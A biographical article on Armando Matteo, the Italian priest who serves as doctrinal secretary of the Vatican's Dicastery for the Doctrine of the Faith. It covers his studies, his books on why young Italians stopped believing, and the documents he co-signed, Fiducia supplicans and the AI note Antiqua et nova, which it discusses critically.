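# Armando Matteo, Italian theologian and secretary of the Vatican's doctrinal office

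## Priest, student chaplain and professor: the career to 2022

Armando Matteo (born 21 September 1970) is an Italian Catholic priest and theologian. Since April 2022 he has been secretary for the Doctrinal Section of the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican department that promotes and protects Catholic teaching. Readers outside the Church are most likely to have seen his name on *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, which he signed along with other officials. Well before that, he was read in Italy for his books on why young people stopped believing and what adults had to do with it. He trained in philosophy and theology, and had studied unbelief before he joined the doctrinal office.

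### From Catanzaro to the Gregorian

The basic dates of Matteo's career come from the curriculum vitae in the Holy See Press Office's *Bollettino N. 0221* (2021), the daily notice of papal audiences and appointments. Matteo comes from Catanzaro, the capital of Calabria, in the far south of Italy. He earned a philosophy degree at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, became a priest of the archdiocese of Catanzaro-Squillace on 20 December 1997, and earned a doctorate in theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome.

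His first publications were academic and rather technical. *Il cammino speculativo del giovane Nicolai Hartmann* (2000), a 24-page journal article, traces the German philosopher's early development from logic towards ontology, the study of what exists. Matteo's book *Della fede dei laici* ("On the faith of lay thinkers") followed in 2001. In the introduction to its Spanish edition, *Credos posmodernos* (2007), he says he wrote it as his thesis for the licentiate, the degree before the doctorate in the Church's universities. His supervisor at the Gregorian was Elmar Salmann, a Benedictine monk. Matteo also thanks Antonio Staglianò, later bishop of Noto in Sicily, who had introduced him to theology and encouraged him to go on studying after some years of pastoral work. He dedicated the book to Agazio Cassadonte, his philosophy teacher at school.

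In the book, Matteo examines the picture of Christianity that emerges from fifteen modern Italian "lay" (*laici*) philosophers, by which he meant thinkers who take an interest in Christianity without meaning to produce a Christian philosophy. He sorted them into five groups of three by the sort of Christianity their arguments allow. For Emanuele Severino, who held that everything that exists is eternal, Christianity is impossible because it reserves eternity for God. Franco Rella stops at the threshold of mystery, and Matteo called his group's Christianity "potential". Gianni Vattimo, known for "weak thought", which gives up on absolute foundations, read secularisation as a way back to a reduced or "finite" Christianity. Matteo placed Massimo Cacciari under gnostic Christianity and Luigi Pareyson, who wrote of evil in God, under tragic Christianity.

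Matteo writes that before arguing with these philosophers, he tried to become their apprentice and to see Christianity as they saw it, which is why he often presents their views at length. This approach is striking in someone who now works for an office that examines suspect writings. He does complain that contemporary Italian philosophers rarely know more than the basics of recent theology. He concludes that Christianity can withstand the postmodern mentality if people understand it as a style. It would still include dogma and morals, but as parts of an experience in which the believer comes to share the freedom of Christ's life. He thought this kind of Christianity would be humbler and more mystical, and perhaps better able to answer an age marked by "the death of God".

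"Style" was a term of Matteo's teacher, Salmann, whose essay collection *Presenza di spirito* came out in 2000, the year before Matteo's book. Matteo later edited a shortened edition. In its prologue, Salmann (2011) observes that Christian faith no longer goes without saying, and that the Church perhaps suffers less from moralism than from the loss of a natural tie between faith and daily life. By style he means the way a person inhabits a role. A priest, for example, must be wholly a priest but not only a priest. He says people acquire a style by imitating their parents and teachers. It is reasonable to guess that this idea influenced Matteo's later books, which trace the unbelief of the young to the adults around them, though Salmann was writing about farmers and doctors as much as believers.

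Matteo seems to have completed his doctorate in 2007. A library record lists *Presenza infranta* (2007), "Broken presence", as a thesis without naming the degree. It is probably his doctoral thesis, because he had finished his licentiate at least six years earlier and his official biography mentions only one doctorate. According to its subtitle, the book is about the destiny of Christianity (*cristianesimo*, the faith) after the end of Christendom (*cristianità*, the social order that once sustained it). Matteo explored the question through three French thinkers: Jean-Luc Marion, a philosopher who tries to think about God without starting from being; René Girard, the theorist of imitation and scapegoating; and Michel de Certeau, a Jesuit historian of mysticism. All three were Catholics, whereas the philosophers in his first book had kept some distance from the Church.

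A revised version appeared as *Presenza infranta* (2008), now with a subtitle about Christianity's postmodern unease. Nunzio Galantino, who later became secretary general of the Italian bishops' conference, wrote a nine-page review of it, *Teologia e postmodernità* (2008). Matteo kept writing about the subject when he turned to a wider public. The record *Matteo, Armando 1970-* in the theological library catalogue IxTheo lists Certeau and teenagers among the most common keywords for his writings, with three appearances each.

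### Students, teachers and fundamental theology

By the time of the thesis, Matteo was already national ecclesiastical assistant of FUCI, the Italian Catholic University Federation, a post he held from 2005 to 2011. FUCI is an association of Catholic students with groups in university cities. An ecclesiastical assistant is a priest whom church authorities assign to a lay association. He looks after its worship and its members' spiritual and theological formation, while lay officers run it. The bishops also have a say in the choice of officers. CEI's *Nomine* (2025), a list of appointments by the Italian bishops' conference, includes the federation's national women's president, for whom the bishops set aside one article of their own statutes and one of the federation's. Giovanni Battista Montini, the future Pope Paul VI, held the same post as Matteo from 1925 to 1933.

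Matteo's focus shifted from philosophers to the young, and his books on youth and adulthood began to appear towards the end of these six years. His time in the post may not fully explain the shift, because students who join a Catholic federation are a poor sample of a generation that has drifted away from the Church. The post could show him the few who stayed and how the Church dealt with them.

In 2012 he became national ecclesiastical consultant to the Italian Association of Catholic Teachers (AIMC). By the end of the decade he worked mainly at the Pontifical Urban University in Rome, which the Holy See runs chiefly for students from the Church's mission territories. He taught fundamental theology there and edited its journal, the *Urbaniana University Journal*, a post he had held since 2019 according to *Who is Msgr. Armando Matteo, the Secretary of the Dicastery* (2023), a profile on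 the blog Il Nuovo Sismografo.

Fundamental theology is the study of what revelation and faith are and whether believing is reasonable. In most other branches, theologians can assume a listener who already accepts that God has spoken. A dogmatic theologian can do so when explaining the Trinity, and a moral theologian when explaining how a Christian should act, but a fundamental theologian cannot. Giovanni Amendola teaches a first-year course in the subject at the Calabrian theological institute in Catanzaro, for which Matteo has also worked. Amendola's *Teologia Fondamentale* begins with what theology is and how its kind of knowledge relates to knowing in general, and treats faith as the principle from which theology springs. The introductory slides, *Teologia Fondamentale 1*, add faith and reason, the theology of revelation and dialogue with other religions. A fundamental theologian who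 asks why young people no longer believe is therefore still working within his field, even in a short, less academic book.

Matteo held a permanent post at the Urbaniana. The Italian bulletin of 2021 calls him *professore straordinario*, literally "extraordinary professor". In the Church's universities, this is a member of the permanent staff one step below a full or "ordinary" professor. The English version, the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2021), mistranslates the title as "visiting professor", which in Italian is *professore invitato*. The curriculum vitae of a theologian at the Pontificia Università Gregoriana lists the two as separate stages: six academic years as *invitato*, then promotion to *professore stabile straordinario*.

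Alongside his popular books, he kept writing theology for students and clergy. He edited a series on the central words of the faith with Giovanni Ancona and Giacomo Canobbio. The series, which includes Di Pilato's *Fede*, was meant for theology students and catechism teachers. In 2017 he published *Il Dio mite* ("The gentle God"), a theology "for our time". The theologian Robert Cheaib (2017), in a review, took its central question to be whether the world has lost interest in theology or theology has lost interest in the world.

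### The doctrinal office and the appointments of 2021 and 2022

On 12 April 2021 Pope Francis made Matteo adjunct under-secretary of what was then the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. Older Catholics knew it as the Holy Office, and people in the Vatican used to call it "the supreme" congregation because it was responsible for orthodoxy. According to a Tiscali News report of that day, published in translation by IHU Unisinos (2021), a Jesuit institute in Brazil, the prefect was Cardinal Luis Ladaria, a Spanish Jesuit. Under him were the secretary, Archbishop Giacomo Morandi, then two adjunct secretaries and an under-secretary, Matteo Visioli. The reporter expected Armando Matteo to replace Visioli, but the title of adjunct placed him alongside Visioli, near the bottom of the congregation's leadership.

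The same report praised Matteo's solid education, his unprejudiced curiosity about critical positions and his gift for joining doctrine with sociology. His first book shows that curiosity. Luigi Accattoli, a veteran Vatican journalist who knew Matteo well, was more surprised, and called the appointment important and, for him, totally unexpected in a comment that IHU Unisinos also translated. He wrote that neither the Italian bishops' conference nor the Vatican had seemed to pay Matteo much attention, and that people thought Matteo was too negative about how far the young had moved from the faith.

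According to a profile in Il Nuovo Sismografo, Cardinal Gualtiero Bassetti, then president of the bishops' conference, sent Matteo's 2020 book on pastoral practice to every bishop in Italy. The profile gives the book's page count and price and reads in places like a publisher's notice, so it is weak evidence of how the bishops received the book. But if the mailing took place, the head of the conference was recommending Matteo to the other bishops at about the time Accattoli thought they were ignoring him.

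Morandi left in January 2022 to become bishop of Reggio Emilia-Guastalla. On 14 February, Francis issued *Fidem servare*, a decree dividing the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith into a doctrinal and a disciplinary section, each with its own secretary. On 23 April he appointed Matteo secretary for doctrine and John Joseph Kennedy secretary for discipline (Holy See Press Office, 2022). The congregation became the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith on 5 June, when *Praedicate evangelium*, Francis's constitution for the whole Vatican administration, took effect. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Francis names secretaries of doctrinal and disciplinary sections of CDF* describes this sequence.

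The prefect heads the department and answers to the Pope for all of it. Each secretary coordinates one section and assists the prefect in that section's field, according to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's page. Kennedy's section handles the gravest offences in church law, including the sexual abuse of minors by clergy, and can judge even cardinals and bishops with a mandate from the Pope.

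Matteo's section has more varied duties. It supports theological study and is supposed to offer answers, in the light of faith, to questions raised by scientific and cultural change, which later included artificial intelligence. It examines writings that appear contrary to the faith, seeks a dialogue with their authors and proposes remedies. Other Vatican departments must send it any document that touches on faith or morals before publication. It gives an opinion when someone needs authorisation to teach theology, and its marriage office deals with the "privilege of the faith", under which the Church can dissolve certain marriages involving an unbaptised person. Catholic News Agency also lists the personal ordinariates, the structures for former Anglicans who have become Catholics, among its responsibilities.

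In 2022, the analysis *Pope Francis has begun a wave of new appointments at the Vatican* described Kennedy's appointment as continuity and Matteo's as something new. Kennedy, a canon lawyer from Dublin, had worked in the office since 2003 and had led its disciplinary work since 2017, while Matteo had been there for a year. The curriculum vitae in Vatican News' *New appointments at the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith* (2022) lists Matteo's degrees, his teaching and his year as adjunct under-secretary, but no longer mentions FUCI or the Catholic teachers, so a reader who had only that notice would have taken him for a career academic.

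Matteo has remained a priest. He is usually called "Monsignor", an honour that a priest can hold, but Italians also use the title for bishops. The dicastery's list of superiors gives Kennedy as "H.E. Msgr.", for "His Excellency", the style of a bishop. It does the same for the under-secretary, Philippe Curbelié, who ranks below both secretaries, but lists Matteo only as "Msgr." Catholic-Hierarchy's *Father Armando Matteo*, a database entry with data from February 2024, also shows an ordination as priest and none as bishop. Famiglia Cristiana's *Monsignor Armando Matteo*, an interview about *Venite ad me*, a document on the transmission of the faith, still gives him as secretary and "Monsignor". Morandi was an archbishop when he was the congregation's only secretary, so the doctrinal half of his old job has gone to a man of lower clerical rank, with the same duty of assisting the prefect.

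## Why young people stopped believing: the argument of his books

Matteo was still FUCI's chaplain when he published *La prima generazione incredula* ("The first unbelieving generation"), the short book that made his name. It almost certainly came out in 2010. Matteo gives that year himself, as does *Perché i giovani non credono*, a review in La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana that calls the 104-page book almost a pamphlet. Scaramuzzi (2018), introducing an interview with Matteo, dates the first edition to 2009, and a list of Matteo's books at IHU Unisinos gives 2017. In 2017 the publisher, Rubbettino, reissued the book with a new chapter in which Matteo answered his critics, and with a preface by the monk Enzo Bianchi (2017).

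### Without the Church, not against it

The book is about Italians born after 1980. In *Figli di un vuoto di fede*, an interview with Lanzolla (2012), Matteo said that the exact word for their relation to the Church was *estraneità*, or unfamiliarity. He said they live without the Church but have no quarrel with it. Years of catechism had taught them too little about the faith for them to be rebelling against it. Priests liked to call them non-practising believers, a label Matteo thought had become a false comfort.

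Writing in the theological journal *Concilium*, Matteo (2015) defined unbelief as a failure to see any link between faith and growing up. He meant something narrower than atheism, and he thought it compatible with an interest in spirituality. He has since been less careful about the distinction, and by 2023 he was writing freely of "youth atheism".

Matteo blamed the parents, chiefly the generation born between 1946 and 1964. He argued that they had asked for the sacraments for their children without believing in the sacraments themselves. They told the children to say their prayers but never prayed with them. They approved of religion lessons at school, and so for the children religion became a school subject. Because the children did not see adults who believed, they could not answer a question he returns to in nearly everything he writes: what does it mean to be a Christian once you are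 no longer a child?

Most of the details in the following example come from Matteo (2023), *Uma fé "adulta". Linguagens de fé e cultura contemporânea*, the Portuguese version of an Italian article. Two parents sign their eight-year-old son up for catechism. Nobody prays at home, and the family arranges its Sundays around football or motor racing. In class he draws, sings and plays games with a catechist old enough to be his grandmother, and it feels much like primary school. He gets bored. But his parents have promised him a mobile phone for his first communion, and a phone is the first adult thing a child can own. He takes communion, gets the phone, and has learnt that religion is something people do before they grow up. After confirmation he stops coming. If he still has some faith at secondary school, a lesson on Kant or a disappointment in love will give him an excuse to drop it, because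 nothing at home has suggested that an adult would miss it. Matteo concedes that he has exaggerated for tragicomic effect.

In 2012 Matteo partly blamed school lessons for young people's loss of faith, telling Lanzolla that philosophy and biology teachers often presented the Church as the last enemy of science. By 2023 he called such lessons pretexts and attributed the loss of faith almost entirely to parents. In a talk to young people at Camaldoli, a monastery in Tuscany, he said that children have "a thousand eyes" and learn about life from what they see, hardly at all from what anyone tells them (Mattei 2017; the transcript misspells his name). In his view, if God is missing from the eyes of their mother and father, catechism and youth groups will struggle.

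### The mothers

Matteo wrote about women around forty leaving the Church in *La fuga delle quarantenni* ("The flight of the forty-year-old women", 2012) and in an article in the *Rivista del Clero italiano*, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Sempre meno suore, la fuga delle quarantenni nuova spina del cattolicesimo* reported. According to *Le donne in fuga dalla Chiesa*, a notice of the book in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, their departure threatens the future of the Church because women had always had the job of passing on the faith to small children.

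Matteo dated the change to women born after 1970 and saw it most sharply in those born after 1981. According to the theologian Carlo Molari (2012), he started from *Ave Mary*, a book by the novelist and former catechist Michela Murgia, who argued that the Church had used a meek and silent Mary to teach women to be the same. Matteo read the women's departure as a silent protest. On Molari's account, they objected mainly to decisions by the men in power that affected their private lives, such as those on contraception or the sacraments for divorced people, rather than to their own lack of access to power. Matteo also had a historical explanation. The Church had treated the modern world as a contest with secular men over who would run society, and women were such useful allies in it that the Church never had to ask whether they believed. He thought that alliance was over.

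This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the rest. The women of forty had a religious upbringing and, on this account, left because of things the Church taught and did. Their children are supposed to have drifted away without any grievance. If both are true, part of what Matteo calls a failure of parents began as a dispute between mothers and clergy, which better parental example won't settle. He comes close to admitting this in 2023, when he asks under what conditions faith is compatible with the way women now live.

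Women who discussed the book tended to emphasize this side of it. In l'Unità (2012), an interviewee said she could not thank Matteo enough, especially because he was a man and a priest, and that women of this generation did not feel listened to in the Church. Elena Massimi, a nun who led Italy's association of liturgy professors, discussed the book in L'Osservatore Romano's *Forty-year-olds, the departure continues* (2023). She added causes that have little to do with family life: sloppy and lifeless Masses, women's small part in decisions, and the poor theological training the Church had given the nuns who taught children.

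### Adults who want to stay young

Matteo spent most of the following decade asking why the parents had stopped believing, in *L'adulto che ci manca* ("The adult we are missing"), *Tutti muoiono troppo giovani* ("Everyone dies too young", 2016) and *Tutti giovani, nessun giovane* ("All young, nobody young", 2018). Part of his answer is demographic. He told Città Nuova (2016) that people had gained twenty or thirty years of life after retirement, and that this had taken them by surprise.

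*Pastorale 4.0* (March 2020) gives the fullest version of this argument. Summarising it a few months later, Matteo (2020) compared adulthood as his grandparents' generation knew it to a dark one-way tunnel that led through marriage, work, children and illness to the cemetery. He wrote that medicine, money, schooling and the fall of old prejudices then turned it into something like a prairie, where almost nothing is off limits to a person who can pay. He doesn't regret this freedom, but he regrets that adults stopped valuing adulthood once they had it. The ages of life used to revolve around maturity and now revolve around youth, a change he calls a Copernican revolution.

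By youth he means health, sexual performance, success and the freedom to renegotiate every choice. He treats the love of it as a rival religion. People look for God where they look for happiness, and these adults look for happiness in staying young, so whatever they tell their children about God comes out pale. They also avoid talking about ageing and death, the very subjects over which an older person might once have passed on some faith to a younger one. And they crowd the young out. An adult who believes there is nothing better than being young cannot teach a teenager that youth is for something, as he argued in an interview, IHU's *Caros adultos, quando vocês vão crescer?*

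As evidence he likes to quote a poll by the Demos institute. In the poll, 35 per cent of Italians over fifteen called themselves adolescent or young, though people under thirty made up no more than 20 per cent of the population. Only 15 per cent called themselves old, though 23 per cent were over sixty-five. The figures are funny and probably reflect something about Italy, but they don't show that feeling young is linked to losing faith. That would require evidence that sixty-year-olds who call themselves young pray less than those who don't.

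### The funnel, the Francis option and Peter Pan

Matteo's remedy begins with a criticism of parishes. He calls their inherited method a funnel. Priests and catechists steered children towards the narrow neck of adult life, assuming that its hardships would make them want the consolation and some hope in the face of death that the Church offered. So catechism could be minimal, anyone could teach it, and the parish could leave the teenagers to the youngest priest. People could become Christians simply by becoming adults, without ever having met Jesus or his Gospel. Adult life has since changed, and the method no longer works.

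In its place he wants a *pastorale dell'incrocio*, a practice of "crossing", in which the parish exists so that whoever turns up can cross paths with Jesus. He thinks parishes should put adults first, but told Bigi (2021), in *Don Armando Matteo*, that they spend at least 70 per cent of their energy on the young instead. In the meantime, he wants children to read the Gospels themselves, learn to pray, and do charitable work from the day they start catechism. He also wants singing at Sunday Mass, having attended Masses without any. In 2018 he told Scaramuzzi that the Church should also go on a diet, because it had taken on schools, hospitals and theatres in an age when it could rely on mothers and grandmothers to make believers.

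The adults Matteo most wants to reach are not in church. Parishes can reach some of them when they come to arrange a child's first communion. To reach the others, he advised priests in 2012 to leave the parish during the week and go where young people and couples live, study and work.

The "Francis option", which Matteo laid out for Bigi, is the same programme in three steps. Believers should accept that the world has changed, accept that Christendom is over, and then look for a way of being Christian, marked by joy, that does not make them strangers to their own time. Nearly all the vocabulary is Pope Francis's. "Epochal change" and the end of Christendom come from his speeches, and joy comes from *Evangelii gaudium* (2013), his programme for the Church, in which he also wrote of a break in the handing on of faith between generations. Matteo adds an explanation of what caused that break.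 He later used the phrase "Francis option" as the title of a book, *Opzione Francesco*, which had appeared by December 2023, when Il Nuovo Sismografo's *Who is Msgr. Armando Matteo* (2023) listed it.

Matteo published *Convertire Peter Pan* ("Converting Peter Pan") in 2021. That October he lectured on its theme to CVS Internazionale, a Catholic association that works with the sick, which published the text as *Convertire Peter Pan. Per una cultura generativa* (2021). Matteo said that J. M. Barrie's Peter Pan merely refuses to grow up, whereas today's adults also stop anyone else from growing up, and that the market benefits because Peter Pan spends a great deal of money. He contrasts Peter Pan with the Good Samaritan, whom he takes from Francis's encyclical *Fratelli tutti*. For Matteo, an adult is someone who can forget himself to look after somebody else. To convert is to put up with getting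 old, to give things up, and to let the young inherit some power while they still have the energy to use it. In 2018 he had even suggested that the bishops stop calling anyone over thirty "young". He did not think adults could manage the change by willpower, and said it would take an encounter with Christ.

He has continued to write for general readers. *Io sono una missione* is a book of daily reflections from Ash Wednesday to Pentecost for parents, teachers and sports coaches. *La Chiesa che verrà* (2022), about Cardinal Carlo Maria Martini's last interview, opens with an affectionate letter to the cardinal (Cosentino, 2022).

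It is unclear whether Francis read any of these books. His view of the Church is plainly close to Matteo's, but he seems never to have publicly cited or recommended one of them. The known recommendation from a senior Church figure is Cardinal Bassetti's, for *Pastorale 4.0*.

### The survey evidence

Matteo's description of the young holds up fairly well. His main source in 2015 was a 2010 study by Paolo Segatti and Gianfranco Brunelli, who found that Italians born after 1981 went to church less, prayed less, and believed less in God than their elders. They thought the gap between this group and the previous generation was too wide to fit a gradual and steady secularisation. Matteo added that only half of young Italians identified as Catholic.

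Some of his other numbers need care. He told Lanzolla that, according to the research institute Iard, the number of young people who no longer called themselves Catholic had risen by 12 per cent between 2004 and 2010, and concluded that over a million had stopped identifying as Catholic. He put the country's young people at eight million, and 12 per cent of that is 960,000, so he presumably meant percentage points and rounded up. A 12 per cent increase in the number of non-Catholics would be far smaller. The rise also doesn't show that a million people changed their minds, because over six years some young people become adults and teenagers take their place. Many of the newcomers may never have thought of themselves as Catholic, which would fit Matteo's thesis better than his own interpretation does.

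He is vaguer about later years. In 2018 he cited research by the Toniolo Institute, which is tied to the Catholic University in Milan, to claim that a very large share of young Italians would happily live without religion, but he gave no percentage. In 2023 he wrote, again without figures, that the share with no interest in religion was growing exponentially, which no share of a population can do for long. The sociologist Franco Garelli (2018), in *La fede vista dai giovani*, observed that young Italians seldom discuss faith with each other but mostly have a clear idea of how religious their friends are. This fits indifference better than revolt, though it suggests they know more about the subject than Matteo implies.

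Surveys can also test the claim about women, and Matteo reports that among people born after 1980 the old gap between the sexes has closed, apart from a slight lead for women in private prayer. In 2010 it was harder to know whether this unbelief belonged to a generation or only to an age group, since young people have often drifted away and come back when they had children. The oldest of the "first unbelieving generation" are now in their mid-forties, and many are parents. If Matteo is right, most of them did not come back, and their children are seeing even less faith at home than they did.

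The causal claim about parents is much harder to establish. In Segatti and Brunelli's figures, the sharp drop comes with the children, while the parents still look reasonably Catholic. Matteo's account can explain this, because it holds that the parents never renounced the Church and only stopped caring about it inwardly. But questions about churchgoing and religious identity will not detect this inward change. Prayer at home is the right thing to measure, and Matteo says surveys confirm that it has disappeared, but he again gives no numbers.

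Even if he had them, and children of praying parents turned out to keep their faith far more often, that would not be proof. Parents who pray probably also choose different schools, friends and parishes for their children. The prosperity and long lives that Matteo describes in *Pastorale 4.0* could also have weakened the faith of parents and children at the same time. Researchers would get stronger evidence by following families over many years and comparing, say, brothers and sisters who grew up before and after their parents stopped going to Mass. My guess is that parents matter a good deal, but that Matteo is too quick to treat them as the only cause.

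### Critics and replies

The most common complaint about Matteo has been that he is pessimistic. Accattoli and Bianchi (2021) both reported it, and Bianchi added that the Italian Church had left Matteo off the list of possible experts for the synod on young people. When Lanzolla raised the complaint and mentioned World Youth Day, Matteo replied that between 10 and 15 per cent of young Italians still had a strong tie to the Church, but that only 1 per cent of all young Italians had gone to the gathering in Madrid. The Church, he said, was used to reaching a much larger share of the population.

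She also asked whether he was simply blaming adults. He replied that Pope Benedict had been the first to say that nobody should blame the young for failures of education. Matteo also blamed the clergy, saying that the Church struggled to find chaplains for Italy's 1.85 million university students. His answer is fair, though the shortage of chaplains has nothing to do with parents.

Scaramuzzi put two harder objections to him in 2018. The first was that strict, traditional Catholic groups do attract the young. Matteo answered with an idea from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, that when everything is fluid, some people go looking for granite. He thought rigidity was a short-lived strategy, but he did not dispute that these groups attract young people. The second objection concerned sexual abuse by priests. Matteo agreed that it repels young people, who prize authenticity, but said that European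 surveys did not find it to be the main reason for their indifference. He had earlier told Lanzolla that the Iard figures predated the scandal, which is doubtful, since the Boston revelations date from 2002.

Other Catholics have taken up Matteo's thesis and added to it. In 2024, a 24-year-old from Lecce asked the weekly *Credere* why so many of his contemporaries leave the Church after the sacraments. The priest who answered began by citing Matteo, then added that many young people know the Church only as a series of noes. *Giovani e adulti*, a summary of Matteo's 2018 book in the Jesuit journal *La Civiltà Cattolica*, accepts that the crisis of the young is the other side of the adults' crisis, and stresses that the Church needs the young more than they need it.

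It is unclear how far the argument applies beyond Italy. Matteo based it on Italian surveys and parishes. In 2023 he extended part of it to Africa, Latin America and India, saying that women there still fill the churches but have less time for church, and perhaps less interest, once they take paid work. He offered no data for this. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *La trasmissione della fede, lavori in corso al Dicastero* (2026) reports that bishops' conferences around the world told Matteo's department they were concerned about the transmission of the faith and proposed a study, and that in May 2026 the department was working on a new document on the subject. But bishops in Kerala or Kinshasa may be worried for different reasons, which Matteo's account of Italian parents who wanted to stay young would do little to explain.

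## Doctrinal secretary under Pope Francis: blessings and artificial intelligence

Matteo spent his first year as secretary under Cardinal Ladaria. On 1 July 2023 Pope Francis named Víctor Manuel Fernández, the archbishop of La Plata in Argentina, to succeed Ladaria. Fernández took office that September and soon became a cardinal. He had been rector of the Catholic University of Argentina and, according to the curriculum vitae that the Holy See Press Office published with the appointment, had written more than 300 books and articles.

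Francis wrote Fernández a blunt letter the same day. He said the office had at times used "immoral methods" and had pursued possible errors when it should have promoted theological knowledge. He expected "something very different" from Fernández. He wanted the office to keep guarding the Church's teaching, but in a way that gave people reasons for hope. Francis thought letting different schools of theology grow together would protect doctrine better than any control mechanism.

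In the letter, Francis told Fernández that competent specialists were already dealing with abuse cases, and asked him to devote himself to doctrine. The new prefect would therefore work mainly on Matteo's half of the office. Francis also wanted the office to improve the transmission of the faith, especially in the face of questions raised by science and social change. Matteo had been writing about that transmission since his days as a student chaplain, but Francis was quoting his own 2022 decree, and nothing suggests he had Matteo's books in mind.

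### What a secretary's signature shows

Matteo's name appears below Fernández's on several of the office's best-known texts. Fernández's presentation of *Fiducia Supplicans* (2023), the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's declaration on blessings, describes how the office produces such texts. The staff consult experts, draft the text carefully, and discuss it in the Congresso, the doctrinal section's internal meeting. They also discuss it with the pope, who reviews and approves the final version.

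Matteo coordinates that section, so he presumably takes part in the discussion and can get things changed. But the procedure doesn't show who drafted the text. A secretary would normally sign a text whether he had drafted it, corrected a few lines, or argued against it in the meeting and lost. His signature makes him jointly responsible for the text as an official, but it doesn't show that he wrote it and is weak evidence of what he thinks in private.

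### Fiducia supplicans

Fernández and Matteo signed the declaration on 18 December 2023. The office had ruled in early 2021, weeks before Matteo joined it, that the Church cannot bless same-sex unions. The office kept that ruling and the teaching that marriage joins a man and a woman, but it allowed priests to give a short, spontaneous blessing to same-sex couples, or divorced and remarried ones, who ask for God's help. The priest blesses the two people without approving their union. He may not use a set rite, link the blessing to a civil ceremony, or use the clothes or words of a wedding. The American Catholic news site The Pillar pointed out that Francis did not approve the text *in forma specifica*, the formula that would have given it full papal weight.

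Many bishops, above all in Africa, objected to *Fiducia supplicans*. Fernández and Matteo both signed the reply, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Press release concerning the reception of Fiducia supplicans* (2024), on 4 January. They wrote that nobody could call the declaration heretical. Bishops could take their time and in some places should hold off for now, but they could not reject the blessings totally and for good. Fernández and Matteo added, without naming any country, that a blessing would be imprudent where declaring oneself homosexual can mean prison or death.

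At the end of the declaration, the office had told priests not to expect further answers on practical details. But seventeen days later it published a sample prayer and said a blessing should take about 10 to 15 seconds. A week later, Cardinal Fridolin Ambongo of Kinshasa, who led the association of African bishops' conferences, announced with Francis's agreement that its members would generally not bless same-sex couples.

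That April, Matteo accompanied Fernández at the press conference on *Dignitas infinita*, a declaration on human dignity. According to Vatican News (2024), Fernández answered the journalists' questions, and the discussion returned to *Fiducia supplicans*. The office drew on the new declaration, among other sources, for its next widely read text, on artificial intelligence.

### Antiqua et nova: two meanings of intelligence

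Matteo's dicastery and the Dicastery for Culture and Education jointly published *Antiqua et nova* on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. Francis had approved it on 14 January at an audience with its four signatories. Fernández and Matteo signed for the doctrinal office. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, the prefect, and Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the culture section, signed for the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

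Scandroglio (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale senz'anima, la Nota della Santa Sede*, called the 117-paragraph note the Church's most important statement on AI so far. Press coverage focused on regulation, but an essayist in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, observed that much of the text is about what a human being is.

The two dicasteries begin, in paragraph 10, by objecting that people use "intelligence" for humans and machines as if it meant the same thing in both cases. When engineers call a system intelligent, they mean that it performs certain functions well, and they often assume that a machine could copy, step by step, anything a mind does. Paragraph 11 takes up Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The dicasteries find the test too narrow because it covers particular intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion,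 creativity and the moral and religious sense. They conclude in paragraph 12 that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

*Antiqua et Nova* draws its account of human intelligence from Aquinas, who distinguished intellect, which grasps a truth directly, from reason, which works towards it in steps. Both belong to a creature whose body and soul form a single nature. The document's examples include a craftsman who sees a shape in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say. Paragraphs 30 to 33 argue that a person develops this kind of intelligence over a lifetime of sensations, feelings and dealings with other people, while AI learns from recorded data. Someone can learn a great deal from an illness or a reconciliation, and the document holds that no device working only with data can match that. Paragraph 35 describes AI as a product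 of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

Paragraph 34 gives the moral motive. If people come to think of intelligence as a set of functions, they may start to value each other by how well they function, and so value an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a sick old man less. This is a serious worry, but someone could believe that a machine thinks better than any human and still hold that a patient in a coma has full dignity. The dicasteries' own view allows for this, since they base dignity on being made in God's image and not on ability.

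### Performing tasks and thinking

In paragraph 8 the dicasteries wrote that AI systems typically handle specific and limited functions, such as translating or predicting the path of a storm. That was already a doubtful description of the chatbots of January 2025. By late 2026 a single system can translate, independently write software that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

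In note 12 they allow that a machine may do "calculative" thinking, but not "critical" thinking. If critical thinking means noticing that an argument fails and looking for a better one, current systems do it, or at least show all the outward signs of it. The same note contrasts computational logic with human creativity, which is hard to reconcile with the new proofs of old problems that these systems have produced. Andrea Tornielli (2025), the Vatican's editorial director, denies machines even calculative thinking. He writes in *AI*, a commentary in the Vatican newspaper, that AI is simply not capable of thinking.

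The dicasteries write in note 10 that even if a future AGI, a system able to do any intellectual task a human can, appeared truly intelligent, it would still be functional in nature. This sort of evidence, whether a theorem or a computer program, therefore could not count against their position. The position is consistent, and it resembles some secular arguments. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a man with a good enough rulebook for Chinese characters could pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding a word.

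But the reply that success at a task cannot show that a machine thinks also implies that failure cannot show that it doesn't. The remark in paragraph 32 that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" therefore does not support the main argument, which depends entirely on the account of human nature.

That account cannot rest on the body alone. Engineers can put an AI system in a robot with cameras and hands and let it learn from what happens to it. Catholic theology also holds that angels have intellects but no bodies, so lacking a body cannot be enough to rule out thought. For a Catholic, what AI lacks would have to be the spiritual soul, to which paragraph 17 attributes the intellect's power to go beyond the material world.

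Turing criticised this view in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the dicasteries cite for his test. He called it the theological objection, which holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given souls to humans but not to machines. Turing answered that this seemed to limit God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit. He added that people who built thinking machines would, much like parents, be providing homes for souls that God creates.

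The dicasteries don't discuss this passage, but what they say in paragraph 16 could answer it. There they deny that the body is a shell with the soul inside it. If a soul and a living body make up one nature, a soul couldn't move into a suitable machine.

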